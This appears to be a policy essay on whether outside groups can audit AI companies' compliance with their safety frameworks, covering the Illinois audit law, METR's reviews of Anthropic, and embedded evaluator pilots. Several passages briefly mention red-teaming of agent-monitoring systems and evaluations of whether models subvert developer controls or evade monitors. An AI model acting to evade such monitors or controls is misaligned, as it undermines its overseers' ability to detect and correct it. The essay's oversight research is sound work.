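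In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law requiring frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and, from January 1, 2028, hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), New York initially passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence.

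Homewood's guide and the Illinois law, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes in detail, suggest that an audit needs five things:

- a fixed standard, meaning a text that was in force at the time and that the auditor can break down into points a company meets or fails;
- evidence of conduct, which in Illinois means all the materials an auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises;
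- independence, which in Illinois means that neither side has a financial interest in the other and that payment doesn't depend on the result;
- a stated conclusion, which in Illinois says whether the company has substantially complied, explains each material deviation and carries the lead auditor's signature;
- someone able to act, which in Illinois is the attorney general, who receives a redacted copy of the report and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

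The table checks the main comparisons against this list.

| Requirement | METR's catalogue | SaferAI's scores | AI Safety Index | METR's Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard | Nine definitions drawn from early frameworks | 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries | Grading scales, with weights chosen by each reviewer | None; METR asked a question about risk |
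| Evidence of conduct | None | None | Public record and unverified company answers | Internal models, incident reports, monitoring |
| Independence | Takes no money from developers, but offers drafting help | Helped write one of the frameworks it scored | Outside panel chosen by an advocacy group | Takes no money from developers, but needs their consent |
| Stated conclusion | Element present or absent | A percentage for each company | A letter for each company | One finding for four companies |
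| Someone able to act | Nobody with a duty to | Nobody with a duty to | Nobody with a duty to | The companies, through private reports |

METR's catalogue and SaferAI's scores are examinations of the frameworks themselves, whereas an auditor examines a company against its framework. The Frontier Risk Report has by far the best evidence of companies' conduct, but a company could have missed every deadline in its framework without affecting METR's finding about whether agents could escape control. Employees, customers and legislators can act on a low grade but are not required to.

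The fixed standard that an audit needs can be hard to identify. Anthropic had six versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force at different times during 2026, so anyone auditing that year would have to establish which version governed each decision before assessing whether Anthropic had complied with it.

### One promise, catalogued, scored and audited

Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its policy that a third party would review its main procedural commitments roughly once a year. The review would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

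METR quoted the passage and marked accountability as present, which completed the cataloguer's job.

SaferAI's 75% score for external audit contributed about 1.9 of Anthropic's 34 points, and Anthropic would have earned the same amount if it had never hired a reviewer.

An auditor would first have to agree with Anthropic on which commitments "main" covers and what due date "roughly" implies for the next review, or else report that nobody could test the promise as written. The auditor would then make fairly ordinary requests for the contract with the reviewer, a list of the reviewer's other dealings with Anthropic, the finished report, and the minutes of the meeting that received it. The auditor would also contact the reviewer directly, since a signed contract doesn't prove that anyone did the work.

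Carrying out the review itself is a much bigger job. One of the commitments to check is the rule that a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements, triggers a comprehensive assessment. Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's evidence into four tiers, and for this commitment each tier would answer a different question:

- structural sources, such as organization charts and board minutes, show who is responsible for noticing that an assessment is due;
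- procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show whether that person raised it and who signed off;
- operational sources, such as staff interviews and walkthroughs, show whether people work the way the documents describe;
- technical sources, such as system logs and evaluation results, show when the training and testing happened.

Anthropic has to estimate part of the rise in effective compute. An assessment is due on that ground if the company puts the increase at 4.1 times, but not at 3.9 times. The auditor must either recompute the estimate or trust it, and so can't check even this apparently mechanical rule by procedure alone.

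A company can avoid arguing over every sentence by translating its commitments into controls, which are specific measures that are either in place or not. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a promise to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release. Controls for it might include two named employees who monitor the safety case and a review of the threat model every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random set of controls and notes any failures. The method is expensive, and rigid controls may adapt slowly to new risks, but they give staff something clearer to follow than the original commitment.

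METR's published reviews of Anthropic don't fulfil the promise in version 2.2, because they examine the company's arguments about risk rather than its compliance. Another firm may have done the promised review without outsiders knowing, since Anthropic didn't promise to publish it. The external reviews that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request also concern risk reports.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

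This line of work began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues described as practice for obligations that Anthropic's policy might impose later. They concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's deployed models taking misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

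For these reviews, METR received the kinds of evidence an auditor would recognize. For the 2025 review, it got existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. For a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had a version with five passages omitted from the public one, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

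METR used this evidence to judge whether Anthropic's reasoning was sound. In the February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed very low catastrophic risk through automating research and development. METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

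METR's November 2026 review comes closest to addressing compliance. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. A company that wrongly concludes its models are below a threshold can avoid duties it should have taken on. A reviewer limited to procedure would have confirmed that Anthropic assessed its models and wrote up the results. METR could dispute Anthropic's conclusion only because it was judging the substance of the assessment, which Anthropic's version 2.2 promise had expressly left out.

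These reviews present real evidence and state their conclusions plainly, including unwelcome ones. However, they do not use the company's framework as their standard, and nobody outside Anthropic has to respond to them.

### What comparing frameworks teaches

One argument that comparison leads to auditing is that it builds shared criteria. A reviewer can't test compliance until someone has identified the commitments in a framework, and Homewood and colleagues cite METR, the UK institute, and Alaga and colleagues on what those commitments look like. METR's catalogue already lists some of these commitments for twelve companies, but it includes only passages that fit nine elements, and an auditor needs every commitment the audited company has made. Zhu's list of 710 commitments, compiled to trace revisions, is closer to what an auditor would use.

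The most useful contribution of comparison is also to reveal which promises nobody could check. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review becomes a box-ticking exercise when commitments are so vague that a wide range of behavior satisfies them. A company that adopts SaferAI's suggested rewordings makes its future auditor's job easier. However, SaferAI can overstate the problem, because a vague public promise may have a precise internal counterpart that only an auditor would see.

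Researchers who have spent months studying these frameworks know where companies tend to leave themselves discretion, and would notice if a company had quietly changed a definition. That knowledge is useful, but a competent auditor could acquire much of it in a few weeks of reading. Testing evidence is a scarcer skill, and reading published frameworks gives no practice in it. It involves deciding which records to sample, noticing when a log contradicts an interview, and knowing when an explanation isn't good enough.

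Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm as possible reviewers, and their ratings support this objection.

| Type of firm | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms, such as METR | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
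| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Evaluation firms are rated "low" on compliance reviews because, as of May 2025, they had never conducted one. No type of firm rates high on both AI expertise and compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation firm for reviews more ambitious than the minimum.

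METR has since gained relevant experience by interviewing employees, reading unredacted reports and testing monitoring systems from the inside. It is therefore probably better prepared to audit than SaferAI or the Future of Life Institute. But that experience came from studying risk, and METR could have gained it without publishing a catalogue.

A scorer who moves into auditing would also have to set aside their own ideal of a good framework. SaferAI scored Amazon 0% for scheduling its evaluations, but Amazon would satisfy an auditor on that point if it ran its tests at the stages its framework names. The same person can do both jobs at different times, but a report that mixes them could make a company that kept a weak promise look as bad as one that broke a strong promise.

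Organizations that compare frameworks may also be familiar with the wrong documents for an audit. An Illinois auditor will presumably test whatever framework the company designates under state law. For Anthropic and OpenAI, that may be the separate compliance documents, which METR's catalogue and SaferAI's scores don't cover.

Cotra thinks the science is too young for so much talk of auditing, but still calls it a valuable role for outside groups to aim for. The state of the science is a persuasive objection to auditing claims that a model is safe. It is a much weaker objection to auditing promises about deadlines, sign-offs and reports, which a reviewer could check without any advance in alignment research.

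### Reviewing one's own advice

METR invented this kind of safety framework and offers to help companies draft theirs. SaferAI helped write G42's framework before ranking it third. If either organization audited a company it had advised, it would partly be reviewing its own work.

The conflict of interest is worse in scoring than in auditing. SaferAI had influenced G42's framework before scoring it, and G42 outscored Anthropic on external audit. That result doesn't require bad faith, since a company advised by people who know what good frameworks contain is likely to write one that scores well. SaferAI also disclosed the connection, and anyone can check its reasoning against G42's text. An auditor judges conduct, and having helped write a rule gives it no obvious motive to overlook a breach. But an auditor that had proposed a clause might be slow to report that the clause couldn't be tested.

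METR can reply that it has no financial stake because it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Homewood and colleagues worry about reviewers who want to keep a large client or who sell the same company other services, and they suggest choosing a reviewer who provides no other paid services. METR meets that condition. As Latham & Watkins describe the Illinois law, METR would probably also satisfy its ban on financial interests. The law also requires auditors to list their staff's conflicts of interest, and drafting help would belong on that list.

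An evaluator that refuses AI companies' money can still have other ties to them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, and quotes its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

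The point about authority is the most serious. METR could manage the social ties by choosing who works on which company, and it could hire more people. But a voluntary auditor who fears losing access has the same reason to be lenient as a paid one who fears losing a client.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The first task listed in the passage Gyges quotes is to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, made a similar pledge on September 12. Evaluators had already worked inside both companies, but only briefly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper led by researchers at GovAI, describes the two pilots. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of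 Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't query the model involved, and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

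Anthropic was the first to act after the pledges. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators could verify that it was keeping its safety commitments, but admitted that no standards yet existed for what they should see or how they should report it. In October, it gave six METR staff employee-like access, under terms that let Anthropic require narrow redactions but not veto METR's reports. Anthropic said that it was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

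OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with four assessors. The table lists what each evaluator will examine, according to the evaluator or the company.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments, which METR will publish | Ongoing |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Tests of models, their alignment and their safeguards | Investment planned over five years |
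| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behavior | Six weeks |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; possibly its monitoring | Not announced |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Not announced |

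The OpenAI arrangements are narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors, since OpenAI was under no obligation to invite them, but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's commitment. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

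One of OpenAI's terms would seriously limit a compliance audit. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Auditors rely on interviews to learn when a process works differently in practice than on paper, and Homewood and colleagues already expect employees to hold back because they fear retaliation or breaching their contracts. Under this rule, an employee's account of a broken commitment might stay out of the published report unless OpenAI confirmed it. Apollo does have the right to disclose when OpenAI has declined to attest and how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of right "meta-transparency".

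### Adherence to a framework, or the level of risk

The table does not cover whether companies have followed their safety frameworks. Amodei put verifying commitments first, but the work Anthropic and OpenAI have announced is to assess models, safeguards and monitoring. Charnock and colleagues similarly recommend that embedded assessments cover, at a minimum, the monitoring of internal agents, the permissions and security controls that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models. They mention compliance only as a possible extension, and they mean compliance with future commitments to slow development, not with companies' existing frameworks.

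Evaluation organizations have good reasons to measure risk directly rather than audit compliance. Companies already use their most capable models internally, recent incidents have shown that this can go wrong without warning, and the pilots demonstrated that outsiders can study it. Measuring risk directly also avoids the problem of weak frameworks, since a finding that agents can evade a company's monitors matters however the framework is worded.

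Checking adherence has advantages, mainly because people can agree on it. METR and Anthropic read much of the same evidence about automated research in the February 2026 report and disagreed about whether it supported Anthropic's conclusion. A regulator would find it hard to penalize a company for being wrong in that disagreement. People can agree that a company missed a deadline or left out a signature even if they disagree about how dangerous its model is.

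Evaluators who work inside a company could collect evidence on both. Charnock and colleagues propose giving these evaluators the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar risk assessments. The evaluators would work continuously instead of visiting occasionally, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and escalate serious concerns to the board or another oversight body. Eventually, they would also take unresolved cases to a government body. This arrangement would supply nearly everything the Frontier Risk Report lacked as an audit, except a standard to audit against. A company could add one by asking its evaluators to test a list of commitments from its framework alongside their other work.

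Apollo's project at OpenAI already has something like this structure. It will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Each claim is specific enough for evidence to count against it, which brings them closer to the standardized claims that Cotra says companies don't make. But the claims are about models, so OpenAI could satisfy all four while ignoring its Preparedness Framework.

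### Who will do the Illinois audits

The Illinois audits will test whether each company meets a standard that it has largely written for itself. This again raises the worry that penalties encourage companies to make vague promises. The law partly offsets this by requiring the auditor to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the people in charge of compliance have real authority. An auditor who finds a framework too vague to test could say so in the recommendations, which the company must publish, with redactions, within 30 days.

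Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law demands. Homewood and colleagues found the same gap in 2025, but there is now a deadline for filling it. A partnership between an accounting firm and an organization like METR would in theory fill the gap. However, METR takes no money from the companies, although the law lets them pay their auditors, so donors would in effect be subsidizing a legal duty of some of the world's richest companies.

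Levi and colleagues suggest that developers commission a trial audit before the law requires a real one. Anthropic is well placed to do so because METR's staff there already have most of the access an auditor would need.
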